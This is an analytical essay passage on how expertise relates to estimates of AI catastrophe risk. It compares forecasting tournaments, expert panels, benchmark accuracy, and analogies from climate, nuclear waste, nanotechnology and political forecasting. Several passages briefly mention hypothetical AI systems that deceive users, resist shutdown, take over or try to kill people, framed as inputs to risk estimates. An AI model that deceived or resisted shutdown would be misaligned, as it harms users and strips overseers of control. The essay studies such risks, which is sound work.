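Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed the estimates of either the experts or the superforecasters. This counts against the view that the experts' higher estimates reflect superior knowledge, because four months should be long enough to pass on the most important facts. It counts equally against the view that the superforecasters had found a clear mistake in the experts' reasoning.

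McCluskey's account suggests that the debate was a poor test of either idea. Teams had to spread their attention over 59 questions, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality. He referred that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

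Part of the disagreement was about whether AI could kill almost everyone. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, was 2.13%. The AI experts' figure was about four times as high for catastrophe and about eight times as high for extinction. Several teams argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to hunt down people on remote islands or in isolated forests.

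Different expectations about whether powerful AI will arrive seem to explain less of the gap. In the follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was then 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. Without that assumption, their medians for extinction caused by AI were 0.225% and 2%. The assumption thus reduced the ratio between the two groups from about nine to six. However, the question that assumed AGI asked about extinction from any cause. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the tournament, gives medians for extinction from any cause of 1% among superforecasters and 6% among all experts, with no assumption about AGI. The assumption may therefore have changed the estimates much less than the survey figures suggest.

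The institute also recontacted a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that most did not want to change their forecasts. In a later project it brought together people chosen for their opposing views, so the gap between them cannot be generalized to experts as a whole. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would most reduce their disagreement. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

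### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's current project asks the same people for forecasts in regular waves, and compares AI specialists with economists and policy experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, say they wanted prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. At the launch, the panel had 339 experts:

| Group | People | Background |
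|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 professors; 30 of the group at top-50 institutions |
| Policy experts | 119 | think tanks and research groups such as RAND, Brookings and GovAI |

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

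Citations played some part in the selection, since Murphy and colleagues describe the scientists on the panel as including "top-cited" AI researchers. But 35 of the 76 computer scientists were early-career researchers or held posts outside the tenure track. The panel is also poorly suited to measuring an effect of research impact, because choosing people for their prominence left few obscure researchers to compare with the famous ones.

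The first three waves, in 2025, covered the progress of AI, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects. Differences between the four groups were small. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between groups, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, which the institute considers similar to what chance would produce.

Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. Finding 32 would be surprising if the comparisons were independent, but the same people answered all the questions, so one slightly more optimistic group could produce many significant differences. The result rules out a large and consistent divide between AI specialists and economists, but some smaller differences could be real. With 76 people in each of two groups, a difference in means is significant only if it is at least about a third of a standard deviation. For catastrophe estimates with a standard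 deviation of 23 points, as in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, that would be about 7.5 points.

Experts disagreed much more as individuals than as groups. A quarter of them gave more than an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Another quarter put the chance below 30%.

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress, while the public expected noticeably less. For example, the median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. People who know more about AI may therefore tend to expect faster progress, but computer scientists and economists differed only slightly, which suggests that people who follow the subject closely expect this whether or not they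 are computer scientists.

Later waves cover other subjects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the fourth, on how AI might speed up its own development. The fifth, from February 2026, included a question about when AI would outperform superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post made the superforecasters sound more bullish than the full report did. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its complaint is a reason not to rely on headlines about what a group believes.

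In the eighth wave, panelists forecast when AGI would arrive. They also answered a question repeated from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that panelists in the ninth wave estimated the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, both from any source and as a direct result of AI. They also forecast smaller AI disasters, losses from cybercrime and the decline of democracies.

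The 2022 tournament used the same 10% threshold to define a catastrophe. It includes disasters that humanity would survive but excludes an AI takeover in which few people die, so the answers are not catastrophe estimates in the AI Impacts sense. The question still tests the effect of AI expertise better than the tournament did. Most of the panel's economists and computer scientists did not make a career of studying global catastrophes, and the two groups have similar expectations about the pace of AI, so a large gap between their answers would be hard to explain by timing alone.

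### Which groups were more accurate

The institute has since checked the short-run forecasts from the 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions, counting each part separately, had known answers. These included questions about four AI benchmarks, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

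| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so less on all four outcomes. This is weaker evidence than four separate successes would be, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, and anyone who expected that would have done better on every one. The Olympiad question also favours people who expect fast progress, because it could count against sceptics as soon as an AI succeeded, while people who expected a gold medal by 2030 cannot be wrong until then.

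The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was about $65 million. Astral Codex Ten notes that GPT-4 had already cost $63 million, according to a leak.

Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was 60 times the actual amount, compared with 32 times for superforecasters. These results suggest that experts may generally expect technology to advance quickly, which made them more accurate than superforecasters about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

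Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

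The check also found no significant correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. With about 169 participants, a correlation of roughly 0.15 or more would usually have been significant, so a strong link between accuracy and concern is unlikely. A moderate link could still exist, because scores based on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill. If only 40% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences in ability, a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as 0.15.

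In both groups, participants with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting other people's answers, gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the top fifth of AI experts on this measure had a median estimate of 3%, close to the 2.13% for all superforecasters. This seems to support the sceptics, but reciprocal scores measure how well someone predicts opinion, and the institute does not yet know whether that goes with accuracy about the distant future. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts because they were better at predicting each other, and they are a small community who often discuss forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts' answers.

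### From benchmark scores to extinction

Benchmark forecasts test whether someone can tell how fast AI will improve. An estimate of extinction also depends on what a powerful AI would try to do and whether people could stop it. Astral Codex Ten breaks the question into three steps, which can be written as

P(extinction) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(it wants to kill everyone | AGI) × P(it succeeds | it wants to)

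The vertical bar means "given that". The review roughly interprets the superforecasters' answers as putting the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 80%. Their 0.38% estimate for extinction would then imply about 0.475% for the other two factors combined. If the experts were right about rapid progress and AGI were certain, the superforecasters' estimate would rise only to 0.475%, less than a sixth of the AI experts' 3%.

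This calculation assumes that the speed of progress does not affect the other two factors, but it could, because faster progress would leave less time to make AI safe. Someone who accepts that argument should become more worried after seeing the benchmark results, while someone who thinks people will easily keep control of AI has little reason to.

The interpretation of benchmark results is disputed. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, worked with the institute on a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (METR, 2025). The survey asked what would follow from several hypothetical developments, including how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change. With groups this small, their average answers would have to differ by about one standard deviation before chance became an unlikely explanation.

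Forecasts of human extinction from AI can never be usefully scored. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to compare them, and if humanity survives until 2100, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, because they gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI and the AI experts gave it 97%.

Questions that will be settled in 2030 will be more informative, though mainly if progress is very fast. In the tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.

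## Why greater expertise might raise or lower concern

Expertise could raise or lower a researcher's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and these effects could cancel out in a group's average. Suppose half of all researchers lower their estimates by five percentage points over their careers because they see how often AI systems fail, while the other half raise theirs by five points because they see how fast the systems improve. A survey would find no relationship between expertise and the average estimate, even though experience had changed everyone's estimate. The average alone can't distinguish between the possible explanations, but each has other implications that researchers could test with surveys.

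### Reasons for lower concern

Specialists may worry less because they see current AI systems fail at simple tasks and conclude that machines able to overpower humanity are far off. A distant danger can seem smaller because it may never arrive or because people will have time to prepare. If this is right, experienced researchers should expect HLMI later than beginners do. Their estimates should be closer to other people's on the five-outcome question, because it assumes that HLMI will exist.

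There is little evidence that greater expertise either raises or lowers concern. Seniority and citations did not predict respondents' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2023, or in Zhang and colleagues' survey of 2019. In 2012–13, the most cited authors were less worried than the AGI group on an early form of the five-outcome question.

Researchers may also have a motive to play down the danger, since their income and standing depend on AI. If so, concern should be lowest among people with the most to lose, such as company staff who own shares in their employer. The Pew survey partly fits this prediction. Company experts trusted companies far more than university experts did, but similar proportions of the two groups were mainly concerned about AI. AI safety specialists may have the opposite motive, because their jobs depend on funders who take the danger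 seriously.

Concern could fall with seniority without anyone changing their mind if worried researchers are more likely to leave. Suppose that half of new researchers put the risk at 20% and half at 4%, and that each year 5% of the worried group and 2% of the unworried group quit. After 20 years, worried researchers would make up 35% of those remaining, and the average estimate would have fallen from 12% to 9.6%. As with AI safety specialists, a survey could test this only if it included people who had left. If the worried researchers moved into AI safety instead of leaving AI altogether, the same process would widen the gap in risk estimates between safety specialists and everyone else.

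### Reasons for higher concern

Researchers at the leading laboratories see new results before outsiders. If those results suggest that progress is faster than outsiders think, and faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, these researchers should give higher estimates of AI risk. Concern would then depend on access to results rather than seniority, so a junior engineer at a laboratory might be more worried than a famous professor elsewhere. Outsiders should also raise their estimates once the laboratories publish.

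Field and colleagues' interviews support the first part of this argument, since laboratory researchers expected faster progress than academics did. The inference from faster progress to greater danger has weaker support. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected HLMI sooner than in 2022 but were no more worried about an extremely bad outcome.

Specialists may also be more concerned because they know how poorly anyone understands these systems. Engineers can describe how they trained a neural network without being able to explain why it gives a particular answer. If this raises concern, it should be highest among people who study the inner workings of models and lower among people who use models as tools. It could be high even among researchers who expect slow progress. The NLP survey gives this some support, because respondents who agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe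 were more likely to doubt research on explaining and interpreting models.

### Is machine learning the relevant expertise?

A researcher can know a great deal about machine learning and still be badly placed to estimate the risk of extinction. The answer also depends on which systems companies decide to sell, how governments respond and whether rival countries cooperate. Suppose that an estimate is the product of four factors, of which only one is technical, and that people make independent and equally large proportional errors about each. Perfect knowledge of the technical factor would reduce the typical error of the whole estimate by

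1 − √3/√4 ≈ 13%

Forecasting is a skill of its own too, and few machine learning researchers have practised it on questions about society.

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and noted that the survey did not ask them to justify their answers. He would rather fund research that assesses each risk and benefit carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but told the magazine that he later regretted it. He objects that the survey asks about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do.

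Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, criticises the choice of participants. The survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES, whose authors study AI's effects on society. She also suspects that junior researchers are more likely to respond because they get less email. The low response rate among highly cited authors in 2023 supports this suspicion.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told the magazine that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, though not "to the exclusion of all else". In the FAQ on the AI Impacts blog, she adds that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI is worried. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured, but the survey shows that it is false. Her argument holds even if machine learning is the wrong expertise for judging the risk,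 but showing that many researchers are worried doesn't establish that their worry is justified.

Her other argument is that policy already depends on guesses. A government deciding whether to regulate AI is betting on the size of the harms and benefits, even if it writes down no numbers. Without a reliable model, she argues, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and that, because respondents disagree so widely, their individual answers must be fairly inaccurate on average. Their combined judgment could still be good.

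The accuracy of an average depends on whether the individual errors cancel out. If the errors were independent, the average of 2,778 answers would be very accurate. But AI researchers read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so they probably share some mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.25, the average would still have at least half the typical error of a single answer, however many people took part.

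Some critics also point out that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to the effective altruism movement. Grace replies that her team holds varied views and that she has written about the arguments against expecting AI to destroy humanity. She also says that money for this work has been easy to find, so the team has little reason to please any one funder.

### Climate science

Climate science has better data on how opinion varies with expertise. *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg, Prall and colleagues, 2010) examined 1,372 researchers who had signed public statements accepting or disputing the main conclusions about human-caused warming, and measured their expertise by the number of climate papers each had published.

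| Group | Convinced that humans are the main cause |
|---|---|
| All 1,372 researchers | 66% |
| 908 with at least 20 climate papers | about 90% |
| 200 with the most climate papers | 97.5% |
| 50 with the most climate papers | 98% |

The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters, gives 97% for all 908, but this conflicts with its report that 80% of the unconvinced researchers had fewer than 20 climate papers. About 466 people were unconvinced, so some 93 of them must have been among the 908, or about 10% of that group. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) gives the 97–98% figure for the 200 most published researchers.

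Convinced researchers averaged 119 climate papers and unconvinced ones 60, according to PRI, a network of investors. When the team compared each researcher's four most cited papers, those by convinced researchers had about 64% more citations, according to Mongabay's *Scientific expertise lacking among ‘doubters’ of climate change* (2010). In Anderegg's study, conviction therefore rose with research impact as well as with specialisation.

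The sample has the same weakness as the signatures on the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. Lorraine Whitmarsh, a social scientist at Cardiff University, told Physics World that choosing people who had signed prominent statements excluded researchers "behind the scenes", who may hold less extreme views. Other surveys avoided this by questioning broad groups of scientists and then picking out the active climate researchers. Cook and colleagues collected the results, including these:

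| Year | Wider group | Agreed | Climate specialists within it | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 400 members of two American societies for Earth scientists | 66% | 97 | 67% |
| 2009 | 3,146 Earth scientists | 82% | 77 | 97% |
| 2014 | 698 scientists at large American universities | 92% | 306 | 97% |
| 2015 | 3,748 members of a general American science association | 87% | 132 | 93% |

The questions differed between surveys, so comparing the two groups within a survey makes more sense than comparing one survey with another. The specialists in the 2015 survey were Earth scientists in general. Specialists agreed more often in the three later surveys, and *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) found the same pattern. Of 153 confirmed climate experts, 98.7% said that human activity was the main cause of warming. The figure was 100% among those who had published at least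 20 climate papers in the previous five years.

In 1991, however, specialists and the wider group gave almost the same answer. The survey included 97 specialists, so it could have missed a gap of about ten points, but it would have detected one as large as the gap in 2009. When another team asked members of the same two societies the same question in 2007, agreement had risen from 66% to 84%. The gap may therefore have appeared only as evidence accumulated and specialists learned of it before their colleagues did.

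The comparison with AI is limited because climate researchers were explaining warming that had already begun, whereas a catastrophe estimate is the probability of a future event. Climate experts are also easier to identify. In a reply to critics on the blog RealClimate, Anderegg and colleagues used the difference between cardiologists and oncologists to argue that relevant expertise should count for more. It is not obvious which researchers have the relevant expertise on the risk of extinction from AI.

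### Nuclear waste

Expertise on nuclear waste can mean knowing how to contain it, as physicists and engineers do, or knowing what radiation does to living things, as biologists do. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

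Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991) probably describe this sample in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, since theirs had the same number of people. They surveyed members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Colorado and New Mexico, two states with large federal nuclear facilities. About 67% of those contacted replied, a much higher rate than in any of the large AI surveys. Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, paid for the research.

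The team also surveyed four other groups. These are the shares who saw "extreme" or "a lot of" risk in permanent storage:

| Group | People | Extreme or a lot of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation | 947 | 69% |
| General public | 1,098 | 56% |
| Members of business associations | 821 | 35% |
| State legislators | 98 | 27% |
| Scientists | 1,011 | 25% |

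Legislators were about as unworried as scientists, though most of them presumably had no scientific training. Something other than technical knowledge must explain their answers, so the difference between scientists and the public is not enough to show that knowledge reduces fear.

The differences among the scientists also have more than one possible cause. Life scientists saw more environmental risk in general, not just from nuclear waste, and more strongly opposed imposing risks on people who had not consented. Their training may have taught them to look for harm to living things, or people with such values may be more likely to choose biology.

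Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government also saw greater nuclear risks than those who worked for federal organisations, private laboratories or as business consultants. The income explanation predicts this difference, but people who were comfortable with nuclear technology may also have been more willing to take jobs connected with it. The same two explanations could apply when company and university researchers disagree about AI.

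### Nanotechnology

Around 2005, Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison interviewed scientists about the risks of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. She spoke with "upstream" scientists, such as chemists and physicists who develop the materials, and "downstream" scientists, such as toxicologists who study their effects on health. Most upstream scientists saw no new or substantial risks, while most downstream scientists worried that there might be some.

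The developers were experts in making nanomaterials, not in how the materials affect the body, and they did not base their confidence on research into those effects. Mody (2008) notes in *The larger world of nano* that only one of them had read peer-reviewed work on nanomaterial toxicity. Nearly all relied on news media such as CNN, yet they considered the public irrational for basing its fears on similar sources.

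Johansson and Boholm (2017), in *Scientists' Understandings of Risk of Nanomaterials*, found the same division through two years of fieldwork. Johansson interviewed 51 nanoscientists in Sweden, and later 23 nanoscientists and 29 toxicologists in California, and watched them at work. Both groups followed the same safety rules in the laboratory, but the nanoscientists emphasised what the materials could do and spoke of them with affection, while the toxicologists emphasised how unpredictable they were. The study is not a fully independent confirmation, because Johansson carried out all the interviews and knew of Powell's findings when he wrote it up.

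A larger survey complicates the picture. In 2007, researchers asked 363 leading American nanoscientists and 1,015 members of the public the same questions, and Mody reports the shares who expected various harms:

| Possible harm | Nanoscientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | 30% | 20% |
| Loss of privacy | 30% | 44% |
| Arms race | 15% | 33% |
| Loss of American jobs | 6% | 38% |

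Nanoscientists were more worried than the public about nanotechnology's health risks but much less worried about its social and political harms. So expertise can go with more concern about one danger and less about another. A single question about AI catastrophe covers both technical and political failures, so the answers could hide a similar split.

Powell attributes differences in scientists' concern about nanotechnology to whether they see their role as promoting innovation or guarding public health. AI has a similar division between people who make systems more capable and those who study how they could go wrong. Such differences in role could explain part of the gap in concern between AI safety specialists and other researchers, in addition to self-selection.

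### The certainty trough

The explanations so far assume that concern rises or falls steadily with expertise. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that the relationship between closeness to a technology and confidence in it is more complicated. He had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, which the military could never test under real wartime conditions.

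He distinguishes people by their distance from the work. Those who produce the knowledge, such as guidance engineers, are fairly uncertain because they know the assumptions and awkward results behind an accuracy figure. Committed users, such as officers responsible for the missiles, see the figure but not the work behind it, and are the most certain. People outside the programme who distrust it or favour a rival technology are the most uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, the committed users form the trough.

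If the idea holds for AI, people who train and examine the most capable models will be less confident in them than people who build products with them. Surveys that only distinguish universities from companies would miss this difference, because company staff include both groups. A linear regression would also miss it. If three equally large groups at evenly increasing distances from the work had average catastrophe estimates of 15%, 5% and 15%, the correlation between distance and concern would be zero.

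MacKenzie's graph is a sketch rather than a plot of measurements, and it concerns confidence that a technology works. A researcher who is unsure what a model will do next does not necessarily expect it to cause a catastrophe, and may be just as unsure that it will ever become powerful. The trough fits the nanotechnology interviews only partly, because the scientists who made the materials were the confident ones. They were close to the making of nanomaterials but far from research on their toxicity, so whether the trough fits depends on which distance one measures.

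### Checking claims against measurements

Climate researchers can compare their claims with temperature records, ice cores and satellite data, and enough shared evidence can overcome different starting opinions. Suppose one scientist gives a hypothesis a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. If they then see evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, the first should move to about 91% and the second to 99.6%.

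No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody has comparable evidence about one. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its users or resists shutdown, but they disagree about what such results imply for much more powerful systems. Hinton and LeCun drew opposite conclusions from the Hugging Face hack. Evidence makes people's estimates converge only if they broadly agree on how likely that evidence would be under each hypothesis.

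When evidence is not decisive, values can have more influence on risk estimates. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that worldviews and ideologies influence scientists' judgments of risk as well as the public's, particularly when scientists work at the limits of their expertise. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment than others. This may be an example of such influence, since there is no obvious reason to think they knew more or less about AI.

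Nuclear waste and nanotechnology also fit this account. Nobody has observed a waste store over thousands of years, and the data on the toxicity of nanomaterials were still ambiguous when Powell conducted her interviews. In both cases, scientists' views differed by field or role. Three fields are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that if AI researchers' estimates rose or fell with expertise, the pattern would be easier to trust if the researchers could test more of their reasoning.

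### Political forecasting

The psychologist Philip Tetlock scored political forecasts for almost two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to assign probabilities to possible events. They made more than 80,000 forecasts. On average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

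The experts were clearly more accurate than undergraduates who had read only short briefings, so some knowledge helped. Beyond that level, more expertise made almost no difference. Experts with doctorates or long experience were about as accurate as those without, and specialists did no better in their own area than well-informed people from neighbouring fields. Experts in demand with the media tended to be less accurate and more overconfident.

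How people reasoned mattered more. Tetlock called experts who explained events through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combined many ideas "foxes". Foxes were more accurate, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialty, perhaps because their knowledge helped them justify what they already believed.

If forecasting AI risk works the same way, differences between junior and senior researchers are weak evidence about the risk, because nearly everyone who publishes at a leading AI conference has passed the level at which more knowledge helps. Media prominence would not be a reason to trust a forecaster either, whether Hinton or LeCun. But Tetlock's experts were forecasting elections, wars and economies, while part of the AI question is technical. In the 2022 tournament, which Tetlock helped to run, the experts underestimated AI progress less than the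 superforecasters did.

Another problem is that most catastrophe estimates extend decades ahead or have no deadline. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the accuracy of the experts in the earlier study declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.
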